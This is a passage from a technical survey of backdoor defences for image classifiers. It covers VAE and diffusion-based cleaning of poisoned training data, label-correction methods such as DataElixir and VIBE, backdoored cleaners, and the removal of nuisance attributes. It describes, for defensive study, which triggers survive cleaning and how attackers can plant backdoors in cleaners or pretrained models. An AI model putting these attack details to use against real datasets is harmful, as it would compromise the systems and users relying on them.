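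Kreza and colleagues also did not decode their codes back into images. A decoder receives only the code, so if the code holds no information about the trigger, neither does the rebuilt image. If the code does hold such information, the decoder may still draw almost the same image from two slightly different codes, leaving a new classifier little to learn from. But if the encoder places triggered images in their own region, drawing the block there lowers the pixel error, so training will tend to teach the decoder to draw it. The five-number autoencoder of Chacón and Najafirad did reproduce its rectangle. Training a classifier on images decoded from Kreza and colleagues' codes would show how often the trigger survives decoding.

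### Large triggers and familiar ones

A larger trigger is more likely to survive because the pixel error from leaving it out grows with its area, while the information needed to record its presence hardly grows. In the linear model, doubling the side of a square trigger roughly quadruples its variance but adds only about 0.69 nats to the rate once the VAE encodes the pattern.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, varied the trigger's size at query time, using a diffusion model they had tampered with to preserve the trigger. Enlarging it from 16 by 16 pixels to the full 32 by 32 of a CIFAR-10 image raised attack success from around 10% to around 80%. This result is an imperfect guide to cleaners that haven't been tampered with, but the proposed explanation, that the diffusion process removes a large trigger less easily,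 could apply to them too.

A trigger's resemblance to natural content may matter even more than its size. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built backdoors from patterns that recur in ordinary photographs. They changed only the labels of the 3% to 5% of training images that already contained the pattern, then imposed the pattern on other images at query time. One version used a small patch in a corner, and the other used the lowest spatial frequencies of the whole image.

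Blurring or compressing the queries barely affected either version. Even under the heaviest JPEG compression, attack success on ImageNet stayed at or above 99.35%. For comparison, Lee and colleagues tested a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to many images to fool a classifier. JPEG compression cut its success from 82.90% to 0.18%.

They did not test a VAE, but it would probably preserve the low-frequency version, since broad differences in brightness and colour account for much of the pixel error. A VAE cleaning the images before training would have no added pattern to remove in any case, because the pictures are genuine and only their labels are wrong.

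### When the cleaner learns the trigger

A VAE trained on the suspect images may learn to reproduce a trigger if enough of them contain it. In the linear model, this happens above a threshold poisoning rate. The most direct experimental evidence comes from *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023), which uses a diffusion model to clean images before training by repeatedly adding and removing noise. It treats an image as suspicious if the predicted class changes during this process, and it corrects the image's label as well as its pixels.

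Cleaning images with a diffusion model trained on clean CIFAR-10 data reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 0.73%. When Zhou and colleagues trained the diffusion model on data containing the same patch, the attack succeeded 99.76% of the time. The poisoned diffusion model still removed four other kinds of trigger, leaving success rates between 0.71% and 1.54%.

Even in the failed case, the method changed the labels of 85.48% of the patched images. But at the 10% poisoning rate that Zhou and colleagues normally used, the missed images number about 730, or 1.5% of the training set, which is enough for a patch backdoor.

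A VAE might not fail as badly as the diffusion model did, because a diffusion model has no short code that forces it to drop rare patterns. PureVQ-GAN removed a faint noise trigger from the 1% of images that carried it, even after training on that same poisoned set. The two experiments differ in the cleaner, the trigger and the poisoning rate, so they do not show at what point a VAE starts to preserve a trigger.

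Zhou and colleagues suggest that a defender without trusted images should train the cleaner on data from various untrusted sources. A defender could do the same with a VAE. Any one attacker's trigger would then appear less often in the training data, unless that attacker had poisoned several of the sources or several attackers had used the same well-known patch.

### Traces that only a network can read

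A cleaned image can look free of the trigger and still contain a pattern that a classifier can detect. Suppose cleaning leaves a fixed pattern that shifts each of the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by one level out of 255. Suppose also that these values otherwise vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 levels. A classifier can multiply each value by the sign of the pattern at that point and add up the results. The trace then shifts the total by

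$$\frac{3072 \times 1}{10\sqrt{3072}} \approx 5.5$$

standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the two averages would misclassify only about 0.3% of images. Yet a difference of one level per value corresponds to a PSNR of 48 decibels, and nobody would notice it. Real pixel values are not independent, but this can make detection easier. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a finely alternating trace has little natural variation to hide it.

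This is why a defender has to check whether a cleaner has removed a backdoor by training a new classifier on the cleaned images and testing it with triggers. Visual inspection and a high PSNR can't show that the backdoor is gone.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit such traces by running triggered queries through the same cleaner, so that the queries contain whatever traces remain in the training set. Across five triggers, the attack succeeded 3.12% to 4.46% of the time, compared with 0.58% to 1.31% for the same triggers in the main experiment. Ordinary misclassification may explain some of the increase, because cleaning damages the image.

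This test provides limited reassurance about VAEs, because DataElixir also corrects the labels of the images it identifies as poisoned. Any remaining trace of the trigger is then on images labeled with many different classes. A VAE changes only pixels, so after a dirty-label attack, every image with a remaining trace would still have the target label.

### Why every cleaner needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can, in general, tell triggers from natural features. Many defences treat poisoned images as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Statisticians typically limit the influence of corrupted points by using some knowledge of how the clean data are distributed, such as how quickly extreme values become rare, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

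To illustrate the problem, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on the modified dataset leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The training images were at least somewhat realistic and their labels were correct, so it is unclear what a detector should have flagged.

An attacker may not need to alter the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an ordinary test picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made classifiers more likely to label them "deer".

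Suppose two datasets contain the same images, including some of cats wearing hats. In one, an attacker added the hats, and in the other, the cats were already wearing them when photographed. A method that uses only the dataset must treat the two alike, so it either removes the hats from both, losing a natural feature of the second, or keeps them in both, leaving a trigger in the first.

A classifier that mistakes a dog in a hat for a cat is faulty wherever the hats came from, which is a good reason to look for all such shortcuts. But what to delete still depends on the task, as with the sea behind the gull.

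So every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how common assumptions fail:

- Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group in a network's internal features. An attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in.
- Some assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which the hat does not satisfy.
- Some assume that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones, but images from a clean-label attack may help.
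- Some assume that the features needed for good accuracy all appear on more images than an attacker can alter. Real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on images with some feature, such as its margin in favour of their labels, when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. The feature's strength is $g(k+1)-g(k)$, the effect of adding one more such image. To estimate this for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. An attacker can't easily evade this assumption, because weakening the feature also weakens the attack. But useful features can be strong too. For example, they say that adding one picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed.

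VAE cleaning assumes instead that encoding the trigger would take more rate than the reduction in pixel error justifies, while the features the classifier needs are worth encoding. If the VAE learns from the suspect set, cleaning usually also requires the trigger to be rare. Unlike the strength assumption, these conditions have little to do with whether the attack works, because an attacker can make a trigger larger, smoother or more common without making it harder for a classifier to learn.

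Yu and colleagues' two-hump argument implies that damaging perturbations are harder to encode, but their results for coloured blocks and single altered pixels did not support this. The rate limit must also be neither too loose nor too tight. When they cleaned unlearnable CIFAR-10 images with a plain VAE before training a classifier, tightening the limit first raised the classifier's accuracy and then lowered it.

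### Attackers who know about the cleaner

An adaptive attack comes from someone who knows which defence the victim will use. Branch and colleagues write that attackers "cannot bypass" the codebook in PureVQ-GAN, but they report no adaptive attack, and all three attacks they tested predate PureVQ-GAN. Zhou and colleagues tested a poisoned cleaner and leftover traces, but they did not design a new trigger to survive the cleaning.

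Research on adversarial examples shows that weak tests can mislead. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, re-examined several cleaners that work at query time. Their attacks used gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. Calculating gradients through all of a diffusion model's many steps can take an impractical amount of memory, so earlier evaluations relied on approximations that guided the attacks poorly. Lee and Kim instead calculated gradients through a shortened version of the cleaning process.

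On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy under attack from 74.38% to 46.84% for the cleaner DiffPure, and from 75.59% to 24.06% for another, GDMP. DISCO, which does not use a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero. Accuracy also depended on the attack used. A standard set of attacks left DiffPure with 63.60%, nearly 17 points more than the single attack that Lee and Kim recommend. *DiffAttack* (2023) also reports successful attacks on diffusion-based cleaners.

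A VAE lacks this accidental protection. It rebuilds an image in one pass, and the reparameterization trick lets an attacker calculate gradients through it as easily as the defender does in training. MagNet, which also used one-pass autoencoders, failed once attackers had its parameters.

Attacking a cleaned training set is harder in other ways. The attacker has to finish the poisoned images before the defender trains the VAE or the classifier, and the poison must remain effective through both rounds of training. The attacker can test the images on similar networks but cannot adjust them to the defender's trained ones. The drops that Lee and Kim measured are therefore not an estimate of the harm to a VAE-cleaned training set. They do show that a defense that stops existing attacks can be much less effective against an attacker who knows about it.

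### Cleaners with backdoors of their own

A defender with no clean images might download a cleaner that someone else has trained. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker who controls the training of an ordinary autoencoder can give it a backdoor. The autoencoder rebuilds normal images as usual, but when an image contains a coloured square, it outputs something the attacker chose, such as a fixed picture or a negative of the input.

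On photographs of faces, the backdoored autoencoder's mean squared error on clean images was 0.0031, which is 0.00042 (about 16%) higher than for an autoencoder without a backdoor. Someone who had trained both might notice the difference, but someone who downloaded only the backdoored one would have nothing to compare it with. On triggered images, the output matched the intended negative with an error of 0.0036.

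Salem and colleagues did not train a classifier on the outputs. But if a defender cleaned a training set with such an autoencoder, the attacker could submit pictures with the square, and the autoencoder would replace them with pictures the attacker had chosen. A rate limit would not prevent this, because the person who trains the model also sets the limit.

Li and colleagues tampered with a diffusion model that processes images at query time, before they reach a classifier. With the tampered model in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier, 78.4% of triggered images ended up in the target class, compared with 10.4% with an untampered model. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same (89.0% with the tampered model and 89.2% with the untampered one), and the tampered model defended nearly as well against ordinary adversarial examples. The attack did not work on a vision transformer, which has a different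 architecture from the network used to design the trigger and put only 10.4% of triggered images in the target class.

Li and colleagues point out that people download diffusion models because training one can take weeks on several processors. VAEs for small images take much less computation to train, so a defender can usually train one from scratch and avoid the risk of downloading a model.

### Backdoors inherited from another model

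Cleaning a training set also does not remove a backdoor already present in a pretrained classifier. Many people adjust the weights of such a classifier or use it as a teacher in distillation, where a new student network learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on a set of images. If those images are clean, the student never sees an artificial trigger and usually does not learn the backdoor. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a patch attack succeeded 99.11% of the time on the teacher but only 0.11% on the student.

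Their backdoors made from natural patterns did pass to the student. With the same teacher and student architectures, the corner-patch version succeeded 96.23% of the time on the student and the low-frequency version 96.65%. The paper claims more than 96% for both of its main pairs of networks, but one of the four results is 94.83%. The transfer works because clean photographs already contain the pattern, so the student learns the teacher's response to it. The backdoor lowered the teacher's accuracy by 2.1 to 3.6 points.

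When Lee and colleagues distilled with images from 50 classes that included the target, attack success was at least 94.68%. When they left the target class out, it fell to zero. This is hardly a practical defense, because the defender would have to know the target class and give up training the student on it. Repairing the teacher had mixed results. One method, CLP, eliminated the corner-patch backdoor, but the low-frequency backdoor still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

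Inspecting a pretrained model may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. With a secret key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Even proof that the trainer followed the agreed training procedure doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can manipulate the random numbers the procedure uses. A defender who has cleaned a training set should therefore train the classifier from random weights, or start from a model whose trainer they have good reason to trust.

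## What happens to wrong labels on cleaned images?

A VAE changes the pixels of a training image but not its label. Suppose an attacker pastes a trigger onto a picture of a dog and labels it "cat". If the VAE removes the trigger, the training set still contains a dog labelled "cat". The classifier can no longer learn the backdoor from that image, but it may learn to classify some ordinary dogs as cats. Clean-label poisoning doesn't cause this problem, because its labels are correct.

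### How many labels stay wrong

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose the attacker takes an equal number of images from each of nine classes and relabels them all as the tenth, the target class.

| Poisoning rate | Wrong labels | Images labelled as the target | Wrong share of those | Share of each other class mislabelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 500 | 5,500 | 9% | 1.1% |
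| 5% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 11.1% |

With $K$ classes of equal size and a poisoning rate of $p$, a fraction $Kp/(1+Kp)$ of the images with the target label are mislabeled. This fraction grows with the number of classes, and on CIFAR-100 it reaches one half at a poisoning rate of 1%.

The harm is usually smaller than these shares suggest. At 5% poisoning, about 278 dogs are labelled "cat" and 4,722 are still labelled "dog". A classifier that learned these proportions exactly would give a picture of a dog a 5.6% chance of being a cat, and would still classify it as a dog. Accuracy suffers more if the network memorises individual wrong labels, or if the attacker takes all the poisoned images from one class. If all 2,500 were dogs, half the dogs in the training set would be labelled "cat".

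*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much wrong labels can lower accuracy. Dey and Islam trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with untouched images and 1,500 wrong labels, or 3% of the total. Most of the changed labels were on trucks, and most of them read "deer". Clean accuracy was 89.47%, compared with 92.57% with correct labels.

The wrong labels also created a backdoor, although no training image contained the trigger. When Dey and Islam added the trigger to test images of trucks, the classifier labelled 99.73% of them as deer. They had used the attack from *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), which chooses the labels to change so that training proceeds as it would on images with triggers. Cleaning pixels cannot stop this attack. An ordinary dirty-label attacker doesn't choose labels this way, so the wrong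 labels left after cleaning are unlikely to have the same effect.

### Telling the VAE the label

Some VAEs, such as PuVAE, take the label as an extra input. The latent code then doesn't need to record the class, which leaves more of the rate for other details. On a dirty-label training set, however, the decoder receives the attacker's label for poisoned images.

When the decoder rebuilds an image of a dog mislabelled as a cat, it fills in whatever the code left out with details typical of cats. At a lower rate, the code keeps less of the original image, so the decoder relies more on the label and may produce a blurred mixture of the two animals.

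The label also gives the decoder information about the trigger without adding to the rate. If the code contains no information about the trigger, the decoder adds the trigger at its average strength for the label, as D-VAE's auxiliary decoder would. At 1% poisoning, every image labelled "cat" gets the trigger at 9% of its full strength. The checkerboard in the earlier example shifts each value by 0.5 at full strength, so here it shifts each value by about 12 levels out of 255. At 5% poisoning, the shift is about 42 levels.

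Without the label, the VAE would leave the same faint trace of the trigger on every image, as in the linear model, but with the label it leaves the trace on all images in the target class and no others. A new classifier might learn to associate this trace with the class, and the attacker's full-strength trigger could then make it predict that class. This argument rests on the form of the loss rather than on an experiment, but it is a good reason to leave labels out of the VAE.

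D-VAE's class-wise embeddings also depend on the given labels, which were correct in the main tests by Yu and colleagues.

### DataElixir: watching the predicted label

DataElixir, the diffusion-based cleaner that Zhou and colleagues apply before training, finds wrong labels by watching a backdoored classifier's predictions change as the trigger disappears. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the poisoned dataset as it stands.
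2. Add noise to each training image and remove it with a diffusion model, five times over. Keep the last ten images from each round, which gives 50 versions, and classify them all.
3. Count the second most common prediction among the 50. If it appears at least five times, the image is suspicious. If it appears less often, the predictions largely agree, and the image is benign if they match its label and poisoned if they don't.
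4. Look for a target label among the suspicious and poisoned images. Images with the target label should be unusually numerous, and their predictions unusually mixed, because they came from many classes.
5. Replace the suspicious and poisoned images that carry the target label with cleaned versions, and give them new labels.

In the last step, a poisoned image gets the label its versions agree on. For suspicious images, Zhou and colleagues train a second classifier on the rest of the data. They accept a new label when this classifier's prediction matches the most common prediction among the image's 50 versions. They then train the classifier further with those images included and use it to label the remaining ones.

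At the usual poisoning rate of 10%, DataElixir reduced the average success rate of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.36% to 1.51%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.09% to 93.35%. After cleaning, 98.10% of the labels were correct on average. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 95.00% were correct.

The figures for the patch attack imply that roughly 630 of the 50,000 labels were wrong after cleaning, down from 5,000. Of these, 30 were poisoned images that kept the target label, about 200 were poisoned images that received a different wrong label, and about 400 were clean images that lost their correct label. DataElixir changes labels only within the target class, so those 400 images make up about 8% of the class's genuine members.

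Relabelling is less suitable for clean-label attacks, where the labels are already correct. In the one that Zhou and colleagues tested, DataElixir changed the labels of 92.80% of the altered images and 3.82% of the others, introducing well over a thousand wrong labels. It still stopped the attack, with a success rate of 1.91%, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point.

Two simpler versions of DataElixir did much worse against the patch attack. In one, Zhou and colleagues passed each image through the diffusion model only once. This changed the labels of just 40.52% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 98.44% of the time. In the other, they gave each image the most common prediction among its 50 versions. This missed 10.52% of the poisoned images (about 526), presumably because the trigger had survived most of the cleaning, and the attack succeeded 63.63% of the time.

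These failures matter for VAE cleaning because it also relies on a single pass. A VAE with a tight rate may remove a patch more thoroughly than one pass of a diffusion model. But VAE cleaning has no relabelling step to limit the damage if a usable trigger remains on even 1% of the training images.

A defender could try to combine the two ideas by rebuilding each image with VAEs of several rates and checking whether the predicted label changes. This would be much faster than DataElixir, whose five rounds take 150 steps each. However, blur also changes predictions on clean images, so this method would probably cause more false alarms.

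### VIBE: inferring the true label

VIBE is a training method that treats the true label $l$ as a hidden variable and models the given label $y$. In *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025) call it variational because it uses the same kind of lower bound as a VAE, which treats the latent code as the hidden variable and models the image. VIBE has no decoder and doesn't reconstruct images, so the triggers stay in the training set.

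The model has two parts. One is the classifier the defender wants, $p(l \mid x)$, which predicts the true label from the image $x$. The other, $p(y \mid l, x)$, describes how the given label depends on the true one. Together they give the bound

$$\ln \sum_l p(l \mid x)\,p(y \mid l,x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(l \mid x) + \ln p(y \mid l,x) - \ln q(l)\big]$$

where $q$ is the current estimate of the true label for that image. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the networks fixed and updates $q$ for the training images. The second holds $q$ fixed and trains the classifier to predict it, while the other part of the model learns to predict the given labels.

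If each image could be treated separately, the best $q(l)$ would be proportional to $p(l \mid x)\,p(y \mid l,x)$. Consider the dog labelled "cat" at 1% poisoning. All real cats are labelled "cat", and so are 500 of the 45,000 other images, or one in 90. So the model should change the label to "dog" only if the classifier assigns "dog" more than 90 times the probability of "cat". At 5% poisoning, 18 times is enough because wrong labels are more common.

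VIBE also makes the estimates agree with an overall share for each class, which it learns during training. At 10% poisoning, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images carry the target label. If the learned share for that class is close to its true share, which is also 10%, VIBE has to move about half of these images to other classes. It does this by solving an optimal transport problem, which assigns images to classes with the smallest total mismatch while meeting the class totals.

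Sabolić and colleagues first train the classifier's feature extractor on the poisoned images without labels, so that it groups pictures by how they look. If the classifier started by fitting the given labels, it would learn the backdoor and its predictions would agree with the attacker's labels. The researchers then train the whole model for 30,000 iterations, updating $q$ every 1,000.

On CIFAR-10, VIBE reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 90.5% to 3.2%, and the highest rate with VIBE was 9.0%. Clean accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 94.5% for the undefended classifiers. Sabolić and colleagues report that the inferred labels match 99% of the true ones on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. They also designed an attack against VIBE's label-free training, using a trigger that moves images towards the target class in feature space. It succeeded less than 1% of the time.

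VIBE is less effective against clean-label attacks, because inferring the true label doesn't help when the given label is already correct. An extra step before training searches for a group of images that lies unusually far from the rest in feature space and deletes it. For three such attacks, this step reduced the success rate from 14.0% to 6.0%, from 45.0% to 14.7%, and from 89.3% to 14.1%.

VAE cleaning and VIBE have complementary weaknesses, so a defender might clean the pixels with a VAE and then train with VIBE. One drawback is that the VAE may remove a trigger that VIBE could have used as evidence of a wrong label. Since $p(y \mid l,x)$ depends on the image, VIBE can learn that pictures with a certain patch often carry the wrong label.

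### Discarding the suspects

The simplest remedy is to delete images whose labels look wrong. At 1% poisoning, a perfect detector would remove the 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images and keep the other 99%. In practice, the defender also deletes correctly labelled images and misses some mislabelled ones. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a method called activation clustering flagged 48.73% of the clean CIFAR-10 images on average and only 48.51% of the poisoned ones.

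Dey and Islam measured the effect of deleting images by retraining the classifier after each deletion. Their images contained no triggers but some had wrong labels, as in a dirty-label dataset after successful VAE cleaning. To stop the attack on trucks, the established method SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, a fifth of the dataset. Attack success fell to 0.97%, and clean accuracy was 90.94%. Their own check deleted 2,981 images and did better on both measures, with 0.20% attack success and 92.23% clean accuracy.

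Dey and Islam's check compares each image with the average image of every class, using features from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels. The choice of features matters a great deal. When they instead compared each label with the labels of the most similar images, a wrong label looked more suspicious than a correct one 96.7% of the time with DINOv2 features. With features from a classifier trained on the wrong labels, the figure was 54.6%, barely better than guessing.

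Those two percentages come from dogs labelled as cats, where deletion worked less well. SPECTRE again deleted 10,000 images, but the attack still succeeded 51.30% of the time. Dey and Islam's check deleted 2,728, and the attack succeeded 24.30% of the time. Even a classifier trained on correct labels put 6.1% of triggered dogs in the cat class, compared with 0.1% of triggered trucks in the deer class. Wrong labels are hardest to find when the two classes look alike, and deleting enough of them also removes many good images. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, the check had to delete 69 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack.

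## Can attributes unrelated to the task be removed too?

A rate limit drops patterns that are rare or weak, but lighting varies from photograph to photograph and changes most of the pixels. A limit tight enough to remove it would also remove most of the details that identify the object. Removing backgrounds or fur colour this way would cause the same problem.

Removing a nuisance attribute therefore requires labels, either for the attribute, so that the VAE can learn what to remove, or for the task, so that it can learn what to keep. Most methods of this kind come from research on fair or robust classifiers. Some change only the latent code and don't produce images that could be used to train a new classifier.

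### Why images alone are not enough

Disentanglement would be ideal for cleaning. It means arranging the latent code so that separate parts encode separate properties of the image. A defender could then overwrite the part that encodes lighting and decode the result. Several VAEs aim for this without labels, for example by raising the weight on the rate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can disentangle every dataset without labels, however many images it learns from.

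A small example shows why. Suppose pictures of birds depend on two independent quantities, the size of the bird, $b$, and the amount of visible sea, $w$, and that each follows a standard Gaussian. Now mix them:

$$u_1 = \frac{b+w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{b-w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that takes them as input and first undoes the mixing produces the same pictures with the same probabilities as a decoder that takes $b$ and $w$. The pictures therefore provide no basis for choosing between the two codes, and a VAE may well learn the mixed one.

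If it does, deleting a coordinate works badly. If a defender deletes $u_1$ after noticing that it rises with the amount of sea, a classifier can still tell from $u_2$, with 75% accuracy, whether a picture has more sea than average. The deletion also removes much of the information about the bird. A classifier can now tell whether the bird is larger than average with only 75% accuracy, whereas with the full code it could always tell.

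The theorem assumes that the coordinates of the code are independent under the prior, as they are in a standard VAE. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. The theorem also covers arbitrary data, whereas real images may have structure that leads some models to the right solution, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains. But a defender without labels cannot check whether this has happened.

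A few labels can help a VAE separate the attributes of an image. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Representation Learning via Filter-Based Adaptive Swapping*, train a VAE on pairs of images and label 10% of the pairs as differing in a single property. Their method, Filter-VAE, encodes both images and ignores coordinates that carry little information. It then swaps the remaining coordinates between the two codes, except for the one that differs most, and the decoder has to rebuild the original images from the swapped codes. If the largest difference is above a set limit, which suggests that the code has not yet settled, the method skips the swap.

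In the bird example, the unmixed code gives two pictures of the same bird with different amounts of sea the same $b$, so exchanging $b$ between them changes nothing. In the mixed code, both coordinates differ, and exchanging either one makes the reconstruction worse. The loss therefore favours the unmixed code. Zong and colleagues used standard benchmarks and synthetic traffic signs, for which it is easy to make pairs that differ in only one property. Such pairs are harder to find among real photographs, though a fixed camera can photograph the same object under different lighting.

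### Giving the decoder the attribute

If the defender has a label for the attribute on each image, the decoder can take that label as an extra input. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) built a VAE this way in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*. The latent code then no longer needs to record the attribute, as with the class label in PuVAE. If the attribute $a$ is one of five equally common lighting directions, this saves up to $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 nats per image.

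Some of the attribute can still leak into the code, especially if it is correlated with the class, which the code also has to predict. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a penalty. Leaving out a second layer of latent code that their model also contains, the loss for an attribute with two values is

$$-\ln p(x \mid z,a) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,a)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha \ln q(y \mid z) + \beta\,\big\|\bar\psi_{0} - \bar\psi_{1}\big\|^2$$

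The first two terms are a distortion and the rate. The third rewards a code $z$ from which a simple classifier can predict the class $y$. In the last term, $\psi$ is a list of 500 features computed from the code, and $\bar\psi_0$ and $\bar\psi_1$ are its averages over images with each of the attribute's two values. If the averages agree for a rich enough list of features, the codes have nearly the same distribution for both values. For an attribute with more than two values, the last term compares each group's codes with all the codes together.

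Louizos and colleagues tested this on the Extended Yale B photographs, which show the faces of 38 people lit from five directions. The task was to identify the person. A random forest and a logistic regression trained on the original pixels identified the direction of the light 95.2% and 96.1% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 43.5% and 56.5% when they were trained on the codes instead. Guessing among five equally common directions would be right 20% of the time, so the codes still held some information about the lighting. Accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% on the original pixels to 84.6% on the codes.

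This is a favourable case because the direction of the light is almost unrelated to who is in the picture. The classifiers also learned from the codes, which are lists of numbers, and Louizos and colleagues did not rebuild the faces under a common light to train a new image classifier.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, penalise the information that the code holds about the attribute more directly. Their encoder receives only the image, so anything the code reveals about the attribute must come from the image. It follows that

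$$I(z;a) = I(z;x) - I(z;x \mid a)$$

Here $I(z;x)$ is the information that the code holds about the image, and $I(z;x \mid a)$ is what it still adds for someone who already knows the attribute. The difference is small if the code is short but, together with the attribute, allows an accurate reconstruction. Moyer and colleagues turn this into an upper bound on $I(z;a)$, which they add to the VAE's usual loss with a weight $\kappa$:

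$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big) - (1+\kappa)\ln p(x \mid z,a)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of all the codes together. It is hard to compute, so they approximate the second term by comparing each image's code distribution with those of the other images in the batch.

This design suits cleaning better because the encoder does not need the attribute's label. A defender could label the lighting in part of a dataset, train the VAE on that part and then apply the trained VAE to the rest. The decoder still needs a value for the attribute, but the defender can choose it.

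Moyer and colleagues made such a choice with handwritten digits, treating the digit itself as the attribute to remove. The code then held mostly the style of the handwriting, and the decoder could draw any other digit in the same style. Slant and thickness carried over well, but some styles failed to transfer, usually between curved and straight digits. The researchers did not train a classifier on the generated images.

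For a training set, the defender could give every image the same value of the attribute or choose a random value for each. If every face is lit from the front, the new classifier cannot use the lighting to tell people apart. It also never learns what a face looks like when lit from the side, so its queries may need the same cleaning. With random values, the classifier sees each person under many kinds of light and can learn to ignore the difference, much as in ordinary data augmentation. Random values seem better when the defender cannot control the queries, provided the decoder can render all the values convincingly.

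### Testing for what is left

Whether an attribute appears to have been removed depends on how thoroughly one tests for it. Moyer and colleagues show this with the Adult dataset of 45,222 US census records. The task was to predict whether a person has more than $50,000, and the attribute to remove was gender. After training each method, they froze its encoder and trained a new neural network to recover gender from the codes.

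The fresh network predicted gender correctly 77.6% of the time from Moyer and colleagues' codes and 88.2% of the time from codes made with the method of Louizos and colleagues. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 67.5% of the time. Both methods predicted the financial label with 84.2% accuracy. Moyer and colleagues could reproduce the better attribute removal that Louizos and colleagues had reported, but only with logistic regression, the weak classifier used in the original test. The lighting figures for Yale B come from logistic regression and a random forest, so a stronger network might recover more information about lighting too.

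An adversarial method was also tested. It trains a second network to predict the attribute from the codes, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The second network predicted poorly during training, which suggested that the attribute had been removed. But a new network trained on the same codes predicted gender correctly 88.8% of the time, so the encoder had learned to make the second network fail without removing the information.

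A defender should therefore train several fresh networks of different strengths to predict the original attribute from the cleaned images, and measure their accuracy on held-out images. Even if they all fail, this does not prove that the attribute is gone, because a better network might succeed. The upper bound of Moyer and colleagues does not prove it either, because the bound includes an unknown constant that depends on the data. The constant does not matter for training, but the bound's value cannot be calculated without it.

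Comparing a network's accuracy with blind guessing can also mislead when the attribute and the class are correlated. Suppose half the birds in a dataset are gulls and half are pigeons, and that 95% of the gulls and 5% of the pigeons are by the sea. Half of all the pictures then show the sea, so blind guessing is right 50% of the time. But a network that recognises the bird can guess the original background correctly 95% of the time, even if the cleaner has replaced every background with a grey wall. The fair test is whether the network does better than 95% on gulls and pigeons separately.

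### Keeping only what the task uses

It may be easier to state the task than to list every nuisance. A defender can train a VAE, freeze it, and then find out which coordinates of the code a task classifier $C$ depends on. One way is to add extra noise to each coordinate and increase it until the classifier's predictions suffer. With $\tau_j$ as the extra noise in coordinate $j$, capped at some maximum, a suitable loss is

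$$-\ln p_C\big(y \mid \hat{x}_\tau\big) - \eta \sum_j \tau_j$$

where $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the image that the decoder draws from the noisier code, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the loss favours more noise. A coordinate that ends up with little noise matters to the classifier. One that tolerates a lot of noise does not, so the defender can discard its value.

The decoder still needs values to replace the discarded ones, and arbitrary numbers tend to give blurred or unnatural pictures. It is safer to copy the replacements from the code of another real image. The decoder then produces a complete picture that combines the relevant features of the first image with everything else from the second, and a new classifier can learn from it.

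The score measures what the classifier uses, which may differ from what is relevant to the task. If the classifier has learned to recognise gulls by the sea behind them, adding noise to the coordinate that encodes the sea lowers its accuracy, so the method keeps the sea. Similarly, a classifier trained on a backdoored dataset relies on the trigger, so a coordinate that encoded the trigger would count as relevant. The scoring classifier must therefore be trained on data without such shortcuts, which the defender may not have.

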